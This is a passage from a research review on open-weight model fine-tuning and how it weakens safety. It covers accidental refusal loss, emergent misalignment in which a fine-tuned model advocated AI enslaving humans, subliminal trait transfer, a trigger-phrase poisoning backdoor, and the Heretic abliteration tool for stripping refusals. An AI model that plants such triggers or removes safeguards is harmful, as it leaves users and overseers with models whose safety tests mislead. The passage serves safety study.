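
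Mistral, a French company, led at the end of 2023, when 57% of new derivatives used its models. Meta reached 44% in August 2024. Alibaba's Qwen models rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026, by which time Meta had fallen to 11%. The method misses derivatives whose makers don't name a base model, and spam distorted at least one month, but neither problem could plausibly explain a shift this large. Alibaba's choices about safety training are therefore now the starting point for more new derivatives than any other developer's.

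Estimates of how many Qwen derivatives exist vary much more. Hugging Face's spring report gives more than 113,000, or over 200,000 including every model tagged "Qwen". According to Constellation Research, the first figure had reached 151,448 by August, compared with 82,506 for Google. That month, Alibaba told Fortune (2026) that there were more than 300,000. If the August count includes the GGUF conversions, repackaging in that one format accounts for nearly a fifth of it.

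Those who modify AI models range from people with one graphics card to large companies with their own data centres. According to The AI Wire, most American open-weight releases in 2026 with over 100 billion parameters were built on Chinese models.

### How many people train models

Download counts include people who train models, people who repackage them and people who only use them, so an estimate of how many people train models has to start from accounts. In *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse*, Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026) counted every active language model on Hugging Face at the end of 2025. They found 505,277 models from 90,351 contributors, an average of about 5.6 each. Hugging Face had 13 million users that year, so about 0.7% of them had posted a language model that was still active.

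The number who had fine-tuned and published one must be smaller still, because the 90,351 include redistributors and companies that train models from scratch. The count also excludes people who adapt image models and those who fine-tune privately. If the clinic kept its letter-writing model to itself, as it should with a model trained on patients' notes, it would appear in the data only as a downloader. It might download the base model just once and use it for thousands of patients. Fine-tuning jobs run on OpenAI's servers would not appear at all.

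More people now modify AI models, but the totals in Hugging Face's spring report don't show that the typical user has become more likely to do so. The report says users are increasingly making derivatives instead of only downloading, and cites as evidence that the numbers of users, models and datasets all nearly doubled. If users and models grew at the same rate, the number of models per user stayed about the same.

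### Skills, motives and location

Surveys could fill some of these gaps, but few have reached people who modify models. Ajibode and colleagues surveyed 50 people who had published at least one model. Of these, 60% said they integrated models into software and 54% said they did research; some chose both. Most had one to seven years of experience, 6% had eight or more, and 64% published one to five models a year.

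These respondents were probably more professional than most people who modify models. The researchers could find public email addresses for only 5,981 of the 90,351 contributors, and about 7% of the people they invited replied. People who use pseudonyms to post models with the safeguards removed are unlikely to be among the respondents. The questions were also about how people find, document and trace models rather than why they adapt them.

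*Navigating Uncertainties* (2025) drew on interviews with 17 developers of generative models, including some from independent online communities. Interviews are better than download logs for studying motives, but these interviews focused on how developers document their models, and research-ethics rules limited them to people in the United States and the European Union. Larger surveys mostly concern the use of open models. McKinsey's *Open source technology in the age of AI* covers more than 700 technology leaders and senior developers in 41 countries, which leaves out most hobbyists. A 2026 Mozilla report draws on over 950 developers and compares open and closed models on performance, cost and revenue.

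The location of individual modifiers is unknown, partly because Longpre and colleagues did not assign countries to individuals, to protect their privacy. They assigned countries only to organisations, based on their headquarters, so more than a third of downloads have no country. They found that organisations based in China overtook those based in the United States in 2025, with 17.1% of downloads of new models against 15.8%, but these figures leave out models from individuals in both countries.

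The biggest gap in the evidence for safety is why people modify models. There is currently no good basis for saying whether 2% or 30% of them want to remove refusals, and the two figures would suggest different problems.

### Whether easier tools brought the newcomers

Longpre and colleagues attribute the growth in amateur fine-tuning partly to LoRA, which cut the cost, and partly to the new image generators. But cheaper tools, better base models and the growth of Hugging Face all came at about the same time, and any of them could have caused much of the increase.

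New base models clearly influence adaptation. Stable Diffusion gave hobbyists something they wanted to adapt, and language-model derivatives have followed major releases since then. Meta's share of these derivatives peaked in August 2024, a month after it released Llama 3.1, and Qwen's share began a long rise after Qwen 2.5 came out that September. The common training tools work with all these model families, so they cannot explain why people switched. But these shares don't measure whether the total number of people modifying models rose. The platform's growth can also increase the number of models counted without adding modifiers, because hobbyists who once kept their fine-tuned models at home may now post them.

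The study also could not test the most dramatic improvements in tools, because its data end in August 2025, before Tinker launched and before coding agents could run a fine-tuning job from one sentence. The 2026 figures show little sign of a surge since then. The number of public models on Hugging Face grew from 2.43 million to 2.96 million over about seven months, more slowly than in 2025, when it nearly doubled. New Qwen derivatives appeared at a fairly steady 180 to 210 a day over the same period, even though fine-tuning became easier several times. Agents may mainly save time for people who already knew how to fine-tune, or newcomers may be keeping their models private, but public counts are not enough to tell which.

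To isolate the effect of a tool, researchers would need to know when each person first trained a model, which tool they used and which base model they started from, with conversions excluded and private jobs included. They could then exploit the fact that tools often support some models before others. Suppose that a new tool works with family A from March but with family B only from September. Researchers could count first-time modifiers for each family in the six months before March and the six months after:

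effect = (A_after − A_before) − (B_after − B_before).

If A grew from 1,000 to 1,800 people and B from 1,000 to 1,500, the tool's estimated effect would be 300 people rather than 800, because B gained 500 without the tool. The comparison assumes that the two families would otherwise have grown by the same amount and that the tool did not draw people from B to A. A major release in either family would make the comparison unreliable.

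Some of the necessary records probably exist. Thinking Machines gave selected users access to Tinker two months before everyone else, so it could compare those it admitted early with those who had to wait, provided that it did not choose the most experienced first. OpenAI stopped accepting new fine-tuning customers in May 2026, so researchers could test the effect of narrower access by checking whether more people then began publishing derivatives of open-weight models. So far the closest thing to such a test is a before-and-after count of the models people made with one free tool for removing refusals.

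## How ordinary fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety by accident

A modifier can make a model less safe without meaning to. The clinic's 400 letters contain nothing harmful, yet a model trained on them might become more likely to explain how to forge a prescription. Researchers have known about this effect since 2023. Newer studies find it in most of the models they test, but the effect ranges from severe to nonexistent, depending on the model, the data and how researchers measure safety.

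### The 2023 experiment

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, first circulated in October 2023, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned two safety-trained models. They fine-tuned Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat themselves and GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's service. Two of their datasets, Alpaca and Dolly, consist of everyday instructions with helpful answers. A third, LLaVA-Instruct, contains questions about images, so the team added an image-reading component to Llama-2 before training on it. They trained the models on each dataset for one pass.

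To measure safety, the team wrote 330 harmful instructions, 30 for each of 11 categories that OpenAI's and Meta's usage policies prohibit. GPT-4 then scored each answer from 1 (harmless) to 5, based on the instruction and the policy. The harmfulness rate is the share of answers that scored 5.

| Base model | Training data | Harmfulness rate before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
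| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct | 0% | 18.8% |

When GPT-3.5 Turbo was fine-tuned on the Alpaca dataset, its fully harmful answers rose from about 18 to about 105. Training on a few deliberately harmful examples did far more damage to both models.

The team used the officially recommended settings for Llama-2, so careless training does not explain the safety losses from harmless data. The models also still handled ordinary tasks well, so training had not broken them.

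### Newer models

Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, repeated the experiment with Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B. They used about 14,600 examples each from Alpaca and Dolly, leaving out anything related to safety, and trained each model on each dataset five times with different random seeds (the numbers that fix the chance elements of training). They then tested the models on the 440 unsafe requests in SORRY-Bench, a standard safety test. Both models fulfilled substantially more of the requests after training on either dataset. The results also varied with the seed. After four passes through Dolly, two Llama models that differed only in their seed fulfilled 73% and 82% of the requests.

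In *SafeTune*, Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four models on up to five kinds of harmless data and averaged the refusal rates from seven safety benchmarks. The average fell in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and data. The table shows the changes in percentage points.

| Base model | Refusal rate before | Maths | Code | Dolly | Medical | Legal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80.3% | −2.8 | −29.2 | −39.9 | −23.8 | −28.4 |
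| Llama-3.2-3B | 78.1% | −5.6 | −64.5 | −44.2 | −15.7 | −35.9 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 70.1% | 0.0 | −22.9 | −26.4 | not tested | not tested |
| Qwen3-4B | 65.5% | −4.6 | −0.3 | −31.1 | not tested | not tested |

Training on code almost eliminated refusals in one model and left another unchanged, so people who fine-tune models cannot predict the loss of safety from the subject of the data. The averages also combine very different benchmark results. After medical training, Llama-3.1-8B refused 80% of the requests in one benchmark and 22% of those in another. Each figure comes from a single run, which is a weakness because Fraser and colleagues' results varied a lot with the seed. The team also works for Lexsi Labs, which licenses the repair software introduced in the paper.

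Seth and colleagues' two case studies are closer to what a small organisation might build. In one, they trained Llama-3.2-3B on 8,000 conversations between patients and doctors. Afterwards, the model refused 57.5% of the requests in HarmBench, a common benchmark of harmful requests, down from 87.0%, and it began to explain how to make illegal drugs. Its score on medical exam questions barely changed, from 52.5% to 50.6%, so a clinic that tested only medical knowledge would have missed the problem.

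In the other, they trained a model on 1,035 loan decisions. Its general refusal rate fell by only 4 points. But on prompts designed to provoke unfair lending, the share of answers that justified a decision by citing sex, religion or another protected characteristic rose from 67% before fine-tuning to 96% after. A general safety test would have missed this increase.

The same problem has appeared in models that process sound, according to *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026).

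### Studies that find little or no loss

Three of Fraser's co-authors later took part in a study with a much milder result. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, argue that earlier researchers chose their training settings arbitrarily, whereas a practitioner would keep whichever version of the model did the task best. The team therefore trained four models on tasks with checkable answers, picked the most accurate versions, and used Llama Guard, an automatic safety classifier, to assess their replies to 1,840 unsafe prompts.

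The larger models lost little safety. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 5.1% of the prompts before fine-tuning and to between 3.6% and 7.8% afterwards, depending on the task. Qwen3-8B went from 6.8% to between 5.7% and 7.1% on three of the four tasks. Qwen3-4B, which started at a much higher 27.0%, improved on the same three. Only the smallest model, Llama-3.2-1B, became less safe on all four.

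The exception for both Qwen models was fine-tuning on a multiple-choice science quiz, after which Qwen3-8B's harmfulness rate appeared to jump to 35.8%. The models had learned to reply with a single letter and often did so even to harmful requests. Llama Guard labelled many of these meaningless letters unsafe, so at least part of the apparent loss of safety was a loss of the ability to answer questions.

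Differences in data and scoring explain some of the conflict with the earlier results. One of Vishnubhotla and colleagues' tasks was school mathematics, which did the least damage in Seth and colleagues' experiments. Fraser and colleagues, by contrast, used general instructions and counted every fulfilled request as a failure. When Vishnubhotla and colleagues scored models trained on Alpaca for both compliance and harm, they found more compliance than harm, because a model can respond to a dangerous question with safe advice. Results also depended on the choice of prompts. After mathematics training, Llama-3.1-8B looked safer than its base model on SORRY-Bench but less safe on another benchmark.

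The effect also varies by language. Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, translated 1,000 harmless examples from English into eight other languages and used them to fine-tune six small models. Gemma-3-4B's compliance with harmful requests hardly changed when they trained and tested it in English, but quadrupled when they did both in Portuguese. The smaller Qwen3-0.6B mostly complied with fewer harmful requests, but it also complied with fewer harmless ones, so it may simply have become a worse model.

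Almost all these figures depend on automatic judges. In *Lost in Refusal*, Nikkumbh, Kang and Pham (2026) checked one such judge against human judgments. They fine-tuned Tiny Aya Global, a small multilingual model, on 600 harmless instructions in English, Korean and Chinese. After fine-tuning, a classifier flagged 17.9% of the model's Korean answers to harmful requests, up from 5.2%, while the team detected no change in English. The rise was just as large when they removed all the Korean examples from the training data, so testing only in the languages of the training data could miss it.

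Three Korean speakers from outside the team then read a sample of the answers without knowing which model had produced them. All three found a rise, but only about 40% to 75% as large as the classifier's. One author had earlier read smaller samples and found no statistically clear rise. The classifier also flagged more of the fine-tuned model's answers to harmless questions, which suggests it was reacting partly to a change in style. Fine-tuning did make this model less safe, but automatic scores probably exaggerate the effect.

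### Proposed causes

One explanation is that safety training mainly affects the first few words of an answer. A model writes one token at a time, so the probability of an answer y to a request x is a product:

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

A refusal usually starts with words such as "I can't help". *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) cites research that found safety training mainly affects these first tokens. If so, little stops a model from continuing once it has begun a harmful answer with "Here are the steps". Suppose a model begins with a refusal for 98% of harmful requests and always continues as it began. Fine-tuning on thousands of helpful answers might lower that figure to 80%. Harmful answers would then rise from 2% to 20% of responses to these requests, even though fine-tuning had taught the model nothing about harmful subjects.

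This account fits general instruction data such as Dolly well. It fits mathematics data less well, because those training answers also always comply, yet refusals barely fall. The account could still hold if the style of the opening matters. Safety can also fail after the early tokens. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) describes an attack that trains a model to refuse first and then comply, which gets past defences that protect only the beginning of an answer.

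A different explanation is that the task and the refusals depend on some of the same parameters. Let L be the loss on the training examples and S the loss on a set of correct refusals, so that a rise in S means a less safe model. Fine-tuning moves the parameters by −η∇L, and for a small step S changes by about

ΔS ≈ −η (∇L · ∇S).

If the two gradients point in similar directions, S falls and the model becomes safer as it learns the task. If they point in opposing directions, S rises and the model becomes less safe, even though no training example concerns safety. If they are at right angles, S does not change.

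Nikkumbh and colleagues tested an implication of this idea. In a model with billions of parameters, a random change is almost certain to be nearly at right angles to ∇S, so it should do little harm. They made two random changes, each as large as the change from fine-tuning. The share of flagged Korean answers rose by 0.3 points after one and fell by 0.3 points after the other, compared with a rise of 14.1 points after the real fine-tuning. The harm therefore came from the direction of the change and not its size. *Safety Offset Learning* also summarises work by He and colleagues (2024), who picked out harmless examples whose gradients or internal representations resembled those of harmful ones. Training on these examples weakened safety, which further supports the idea.

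Researchers disagree about whether the parameters relevant to safety form a compact group. According to Seth and colleagues' review, some studies locate safety in a few directions that ordinary training overwrites, but another found no clean way to separate safety from capability. A repair that protected parameters shared by both would also block some useful learning. Models also seem to differ in the direction their behavior shifts. In Hawkins and colleagues' experiments, small internal shifts made the Llama models more compliant and made Gemma-3-4B and Qwen3-4B less compliant.

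The oldest explanation is forgetting, the tendency of neural networks to lose old skills when they learn new ones. Fraser and colleagues tested for it by having Llama-3.2-1B answer the Alpaca and Dolly questions, then training the model on its own answers. It lost far less safety than it did when trained on answers people had written. This suggests that the loss comes mostly from new content in the training data, not from the tools used, LoRA and quantization.

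The experiment is weaker evidence for forgetting in particular. A model's own answers exert almost no pull on its parameters. Averaged over everything the model might write, the gradient is exactly zero:

Σ p(y | x) ∇log p(y | x) = ∇ Σ p(y | x) = ∇1 = 0,

where the sums run over all possible answers y. Training on a sample of those answers changes the model only a little, so every theory predicts little harm.

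Other evidence suggests that fine-tuning does not make the models forget what harm is. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that a simple classifier could still identify harmfulness from a model's internal activity after refusals had declined. The link between recognising a harmful request and refusing it seems to weaken instead. Vishnubhotla and colleagues also found that harmfulness usually rose during the first two passes through the data and then fell, whereas simple forgetting should get worse with more training. Fraser and colleagues did not see this later fall.

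A variant called elasticity avoids some of these problems. It holds that fine-tuning moves a model back towards its behaviour before safety training, because pretraining used far more data than safety training did. That would explain why a small amount of fine-tuning can undo so much safety training, but not why fine-tuning on mathematics has such different effects from fine-tuning on general instructions.

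General damage to the model does not fully explain the loss of safety. Nikkumbh and colleagues also trained Tiny Aya to summarise news, and flagged Korean answers still rose by 4.5 points even though the model improved at the task. The model lost some general ability, so this experiment does not completely separate the two effects. Overlap has the most direct experimental support of the proposed causes, and it is compatible with the idea that refusals depend heavily on an answer's first words.

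### Fine-tuned models in public circulation

Most of these studies tested models that the researchers had trained themselves. Han and Takahashi, in *Safety Direction Adapter* (November 2026), instead tested models that other people had posted on Hugging Face. They compared eight derivatives of Llama-3.2-1B and four of Qwen3-1.7B, each with the developer's instruction-trained model. They ran 15 benchmarks and put the results on scales from 0 to 100. A higher safety score means less help with harmful requests.

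| Derivative | Change in safety score | Change in acceptance of harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| **Llama-3.2-1B** | | |
| Meta's model before instruction training | −17.5 | +3.5 |
| Aegis-SFT-DPO | −14.2 | −0.8 |
| Instruct-v2-FC | −5.7 | −1.7 |
| code-instruct | −3.1 | +12.6 |
| CyberXP_Agent | −2.0 | +10.3 |
| Abliterated | −1.9 | −2.0 |
| APIGen-FC-v0.1 | −1.1 | −0.9 |
| Vikhr-Instruct | +6.2 | −0.5 |
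| Average of eight | −4.9 | +2.6 |
| **Qwen3-1.7B** | | |
| Sushi-Coder | −13.5 | −9.0 |
| hh_harmful | −2.7 | −18.6 |
| DynaGuard-1.7B | +0.5 | −23.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-FC | +18.5 | −29.7 |
| Average of four | +0.7 | −20.1 |

The Llama average overstates the effect of ordinary fine-tuning. One of the eight "derivatives" is Meta's own model from before instruction training, which had not been fine-tuned at all. Without that model and Aegis-SFT-DPO, the average loss for the other six is 1.25 points. The Qwen average is also misleading, because its small gain comes from one model that became much more cautious in general and refused many more harmless requests.

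The sample is also small and far from random. Han and Takahashi began with about 2,700 derivatives of four base models, had a language model rate each one's documentation, and then chose a varied set by hand from the best-documented ones. They deliberately included unsafe models, such as one whose maker had removed its refusals on purpose. Poorly documented models, which may be more typical of beginners, had little chance of selection.

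The result for that deliberately altered model, labelled "Abliterated", is another reason to doubt the measurements. Its safety score fell by only 1.9 points, although the alteration was meant to make it refuse less. Either the alteration worked badly or the score is not very sensitive. The scoring was also noisy, since three AI judges labelled every answer and all three agreed on only 22.4% of them. Han and Takahashi treat the sizes of the changes as rough indications.

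They also tested larger models. Four derivatives of Llama-3.1-8B averaged 1.4 points higher on safety than their base model, and four derivatives of Qwen3.5-27B averaged 2.3 points lower. These results show that public derivatives of the same base model can differ by more than 20 points, so a buyer or user cannot rely on the base model's reputation. The results do not establish how common accidental safety loss is on Hugging Face.

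### Narrow flaws that spread

Fine-tuning on harmless data can make a model refuse less often. If the data has a hidden flaw, the model can learn one narrow kind of bad behaviour and then behave badly on unrelated subjects, which is called emergent misalignment.

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests whose answers contained security holes and did not warn the user. The resulting model wrote insecure code, as expected. But when the team asked it open-ended questions unrelated to programming, it sometimes gave malicious advice or asserted that AI should enslave humans. On a set of selected questions, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o almost never did.

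In a control experiment, the team kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that the user asked for it for a computer security class. The broad misbehaviour disappeared. The model seems to have learned from the implied attitude towards the user and not just from the faulty code.

*Knowingly Wrong* (2026) recounts that later researchers produced the effect with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of extreme sports. The medical version is the most relevant to the clinic, because if its old letters contained systematically dangerous advice, a model fine-tuned on them might also behave badly on tasks other than writing letters. According to the research reviewed in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), the effect appears across model families and sizes, and even a LoRA adapter of rank 1, the smallest possible, can produce it.

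Researchers still disagree about why training on such a narrow task affects a model's behaviour more broadly. Several teams have found that the training shifts a model's internal activity along a few consistent directions, some of which correspond to recognisable traits. This suggests that the training strengthens a general tendency the model already had. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that fits this view. The model's internal activity on a question before any fine-tuning partly predicted whether it would answer that question badly afterwards. The researchers also varied the training schedule, but found no strong example of a model that learned the narrow task equally well while staying better aligned.

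*Knowingly Wrong* proposes, more specifically, that training a model on statements that conflict with its own beliefs can cause misalignment. It builds on an earlier finding that training on mathematics problems with invalid solutions made a model more inclined towards "evil" answers. If this is right, answers the model already recognises as wrong would be more harmful than mistakes on subjects it knows little about, and carelessly collected data could be harmful even if nothing in it looks malicious.

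The size of the effect is uncertain. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* cites a 2026 study in which the measured rate of misalignment changed substantially when researchers scored the same answers with a different judge or threshold. The usual measure also does not distinguish misalignment from a general loss of ability. The original experiments used datasets in which every example had the flaw, whereas a newcomer's data would more likely mix good and bad examples.

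Mixing in good data does not reliably protect a model. *Knowingly Wrong* describes another 2026 study in which researchers diluted the bad data with good data and, separately, gave the model further harmless training. In both cases the misalignment disappeared from general tests but remained when a prompt resembled the original training data. The clinic's model could therefore pass a general safety test and still behave badly when given a visit note.

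### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Newcomers often use an existing model to write their training examples, which may pass on traits that aren't visible in the text. Cloud and colleagues demonstrated this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. They told a "teacher" model that it loved owls and had it continue sequences of numbers. They filtered the output so that only numbers remained, then used it to fine-tune a "student", a fresh copy of the same base model. The student then named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. Harmful traits could pass in the same way, so a modifier who read every training example would find nothing to remove.

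A short calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose that the teacher and student start with the same parameters and that the teacher's have since moved by a small amount d. Let J be the matrix that describes how the model's outputs on the training prompts respond to changes in its parameters. The teacher's outputs now differ from the student's by about Jd. One small training step to reduce the squared difference moves the student by a positive multiple of JᵀJd. Its overlap with the teacher's own movement is

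d · JᵀJd = ‖Jd‖² ≥ 0.

The student therefore moves towards the teacher, or at least not away from it, whatever the prompts are about. Cloud and colleagues proved a more general version of this result. Their proof covers only a single small training step, so it does not guarantee that a trait will survive a full training run, and the result does not hold if the two models started with different parameters.

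That condition limits the danger. Sharma and Abid's image-prompt project did not meet it because its teacher and student were models of different sizes. Someone who generates data with one derivative of Qwen2.5-7B and trains another derivative on it would come much closer to meeting it.

Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and also in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, while another team found it in Gemma-3-4B. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) argues that LoRA produces the effect. That would make it less fundamental, but newcomers could still encounter it because LoRA is the method they are most likely to use. A later paper, *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), suggests that related traits can also be transmitted. It gave teachers 30 different favourite colours and found that students picked up related colours as well as the intended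 one, especially early in training.

These experiments mostly concern harmless preferences in data generated by a single teacher model. They show that reading the examples is not a complete check, but not that subliminal learning has damaged any model in public use.

### Contaminated datasets

Public datasets also have more ordinary faults. Nikkumbh and colleagues drew their training examples from Bactrian-X, a public multilingual collection. Before training, they screened their selection with a classifier, which removed 26 items that were unsafe or refusals. A spot check of the Korean examples then found faults in 7 out of 30, above the team's limit of 3, and a filtered version failed too. These quality problems did not cause the loss of safety, which also occurred without the Korean examples. But the team found them only because it had planned a check, and a beginner who downloads the same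 collection may never do one.

A dataset can pass an automatic filter and still contain a great deal of harmful material. Qi and colleagues ran 100 plainly harmful answers through three common moderation tools. OpenAI's tool flagged 21% of them, Google's Perspective 17% and an open-source program called Detoxify 27%. GPT-4, given a detailed policy, flagged all of them. These results are for the tools of 2023. A 2024 study by Bowen and colleagues, cited by Fraser and colleagues, found that even a low percentage of harmful examples in otherwise harmless data could weaken a model's safety.

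Somebody who wanted to poison a public dataset could also hide the effect from safety tests. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 100 harmful examples whose requests all ended in the same few meaningless words, mixed with 100 examples of proper refusals. The model's harmfulness rate was 4.2% on harmful requests without those words, close to the original 1.8%, but 63.3% on requests with them. Someone who unknowingly fine-tuned a model on such data could test it and conclude that it was safe.

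Most of the evidence so far concerns what contaminated data can do, and none of these experiments measures how many public datasets contain harmful or poisoned examples. *Knowingly Wrong* describes one promising way to find out, which compares a dataset with a model's internal traits and flags suspicious collections before training.

### Whether inexperience makes it worse

Experts also weaken models' safety by accident. The researchers in these studies knew how to train models, and many followed recommended settings. Teams that build specialist medical models have experience too, yet several of their models are less safe than the general models they started from. In *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a test of medical conversations in Japanese, Qwen3-8B scored 5.60 for safety, while II-Medical-8B, a specialist model built from it, scored 4.50. The gap was wider between the 32-billion-parameter versions,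 which scored 6.40 and 4.85.

Two other comparisons also found that specialist training can reduce safety. *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026) found that a medical version of Qwen3-8B did worse than the original on every safety measure. It gave biased judgments in 13 of 40 pairs of cases that differed only in the patient's demographic details, compared with 6 of 40 for the original, although a gap of that size could be due to chance. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found lower safety in three medical models (Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe) but consistent improvement in a fourth, UltraMedical. Specialist training can therefore preserve safety, but expertise in medicine or AI does not ensure that it will.

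Inexperience could still increase the damage. Qi and colleagues found that safety fell further when they raised the learning rate and reduced the batch size, and a beginner is more likely to choose bad settings. But the tutorials and automatic defaults that beginners rely on may steer them away from extreme values. Beginners are probably also more likely to use a public dataset without inspecting it, although no measurement confirms this.

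Experts and newcomers probably differ more in whether they notice the problem. Fraser and colleagues think that most well-meaning developers do not know their models have become less safe, and official guides that leave out refusal tests make this more likely. Test results can also be misleading. The loan model looked nearly unchanged on a general benchmark, the multiple-choice models looked dangerous because they answered with single letters, and Tiny Aya's losses appeared in Korean but not in English. An expert has a better chance of recognising such errors. Nikkumbh and colleagues reported 26 problems with the software tools they used, tools that many newcomers would have trusted.

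Signs of care on a model's public page are a poor guide to its safety. In Han and Takahashi's sample, some models with a safety note in their documentation showed almost no change in safety after fine-tuning, while others became much less safe.

No study here compares beginners with experts directly. Researchers could do so by giving both groups the same base model, data and task, then measuring how much safety each finished model lost and how many people in each group noticed the loss before they were ready to publish. If the losses were similar but only the experts noticed, better default tests would help beginners more than lessons in training technique.

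## How one easy tool changed the supply of models without safeguards

The programmer Philipp Emanuel Weidmann released the tool, Heretic, on the code-sharing site GitHub in late 2025. It automates abliteration, which removes a model's refusals by editing its parameters directly, and a run can finish in a few minutes. Abliteration isn't strictly fine-tuning because it needs no training run, but it also produces a derivative model. Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), a report by the US broadcaster NPR, quotes the head of an AI security company, who says the job used to take a senior data scientist at a leading lab and now takes a $400 laptop.

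The best evidence of Heretic's effect comes from 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026). In the months after Heretic appeared, people posted new models with their safeguards removed almost four times as fast as before. Heretic probably caused most of that rise. It accounts for less of the growth in the number of people making such models, and the number of applications built on them was already growing before Heretic appeared.

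### How the study counted models

The study covers January 2024 to early March 2026. The team searched Hugging Face for 55 telltale terms, some of them Chinese or Japanese, and listed everything that 15 prolific accounts had posted. This produced 17,727 candidates, which GPT-5 sorted into categories. It rejected 30% as false matches and left 12,360:

- 3,471 originals, meaning models whose makers had deliberately weakened their safety behaviour
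- 8,164 compressed copies of such models
- 547 merges with other models
- 178 datasets for removing safeguards

Nobody checked GPT-5's decisions against human judgments, so the error rate is unknown. The team also didn't test whether the models complied with harmful requests. An earlier study, *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025), offers some reassurance about the labels. Sokhansanj gave 50 unsafe prompts to 20 modified models and five unmodified ones. On average, the modified models complied at least partly with 80% of the prompts, compared with 19% for the unmodified models. Individual labels can still mislead, as with the "Abliterated" Llama model that had lost only 1.9 points of safety in Han and Takahashi's tests.

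Trends within a single study are more trustworthy than comparisons between studies, because the studies counted models differently. Sokhansanj found 8,608 repositories by September 2025, using a list of search terms that included "roleplay". *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports 11,598 models, but that total includes some that had never had safety training, such as an early Mistral model with 19 million downloads. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models tagged "abliterated", "uncensored" or "heretic" in July 2026. 10a Labs had found about twice as many four months earlier with a wider search.

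### Before and after Heretic

The table compares the 22 months before Heretic with the roughly four and a half months after. The last row follows from the one above it.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| New originals per month | about 89 | about 338 |
| Producers so far, at the end of the period | about 640 | at least 1,055 |
| New producers per month | about 29 | about 92 |

The team found no Heretic models from October 2025 but 132 from November, or 55.5% of that month's originals. The share was 54% in the first months of 2026.

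People who used Heretic were also more likely to publish more than one model. About 48.7% of them posted just one, compared with 69% to 75% of people who removed safeguards by fine-tuning. Heretic users averaged 4.6 models each, while the average was 3.5 for users of TransformerLens, a programming library for examining a model's internals, and 2.1 for users of one common type of fine-tuning.

The difference in one-off publishing is more striking because Heretic users had less than five months to post a second model, while some of the others had two years. But it is weaker evidence of lasting commitment, because when a run takes minutes, someone can post five models in an afternoon and never return. A few enthusiasts also raise the average. One account, MuXodious, used Heretic on models from 72 families in 79 days, or about 27 models a month.

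### How much of the rise Heretic explains

If Heretic's share was 54% throughout the later period, the monthly figures divide as follows:

338 × 0.54 ≈ 183 originals made with Heretic,

338 − 183 = 155 originals made in other ways.

The other methods also grew, from 89 a month to about 155. Heretic accounts for about 183 of the total rise of 249 a month, or 73%. That share could be too high, since some Heretic users would otherwise have removed safeguards another way. It could also be too low, because 21% of all originals carry no sign of how they were made, and another 17% are recognisably abliterated but with no tool named.

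The number of models on Hugging Face nearly doubled in 2025, and the midpoints of the two periods are about 13 months apart. If the supply of models stripped of safeguards had grown at the same rate, it would have reached about 178 a month without Heretic. Heretic would then account for 160 of the 249, or 64%, which is close to the first estimate. Both estimates are rough. Sokhansanj observed that growth in these models was slowing by August 2025, and if it would have kept slowing without Heretic, the tool's share is larger.

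New base models are another possible cause, though the timing fits this jump less well than earlier surges. Sokhansanj noticed that those surges followed major releases, including Llama 2 and Mistral's first models in 2023. Qwen3.5, a major release from the most popular family, came out in February 2026, three months after this jump began. The mix of base models also changed little. Chinese models' share of new repositories climbed from 1% in early 2024 to 55% by the second quarter of 2025, then stayed between 43% and 51%. A surge driven by one new Chinese model should have raised that share.

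Heretic most likely let people act on a demand that already existed. Demand also grew. Lambert and Brand report that cumulative downloads of leading open language models rose from 339 million to 2.04 billion in the year to March 2026, and more people running open models would mean more people annoyed by refusals, whatever tools existed. But demand that builds over a year does not explain why Heretic went from no recorded output in October to more than half of the total in November.

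The team's search method may exaggerate the rise. Makers often put "heretic" in a model's name or tags, so a keyword search can find these models easily, but it would miss an older fine-tuned model with a fanciful name and no description. The team also dated each model by when its maker posted it, so the count leaves out models deleted before the search, and older models had more time to be deleted. Neither bias seems large enough to produce a fourfold increase, though nobody has measured them.

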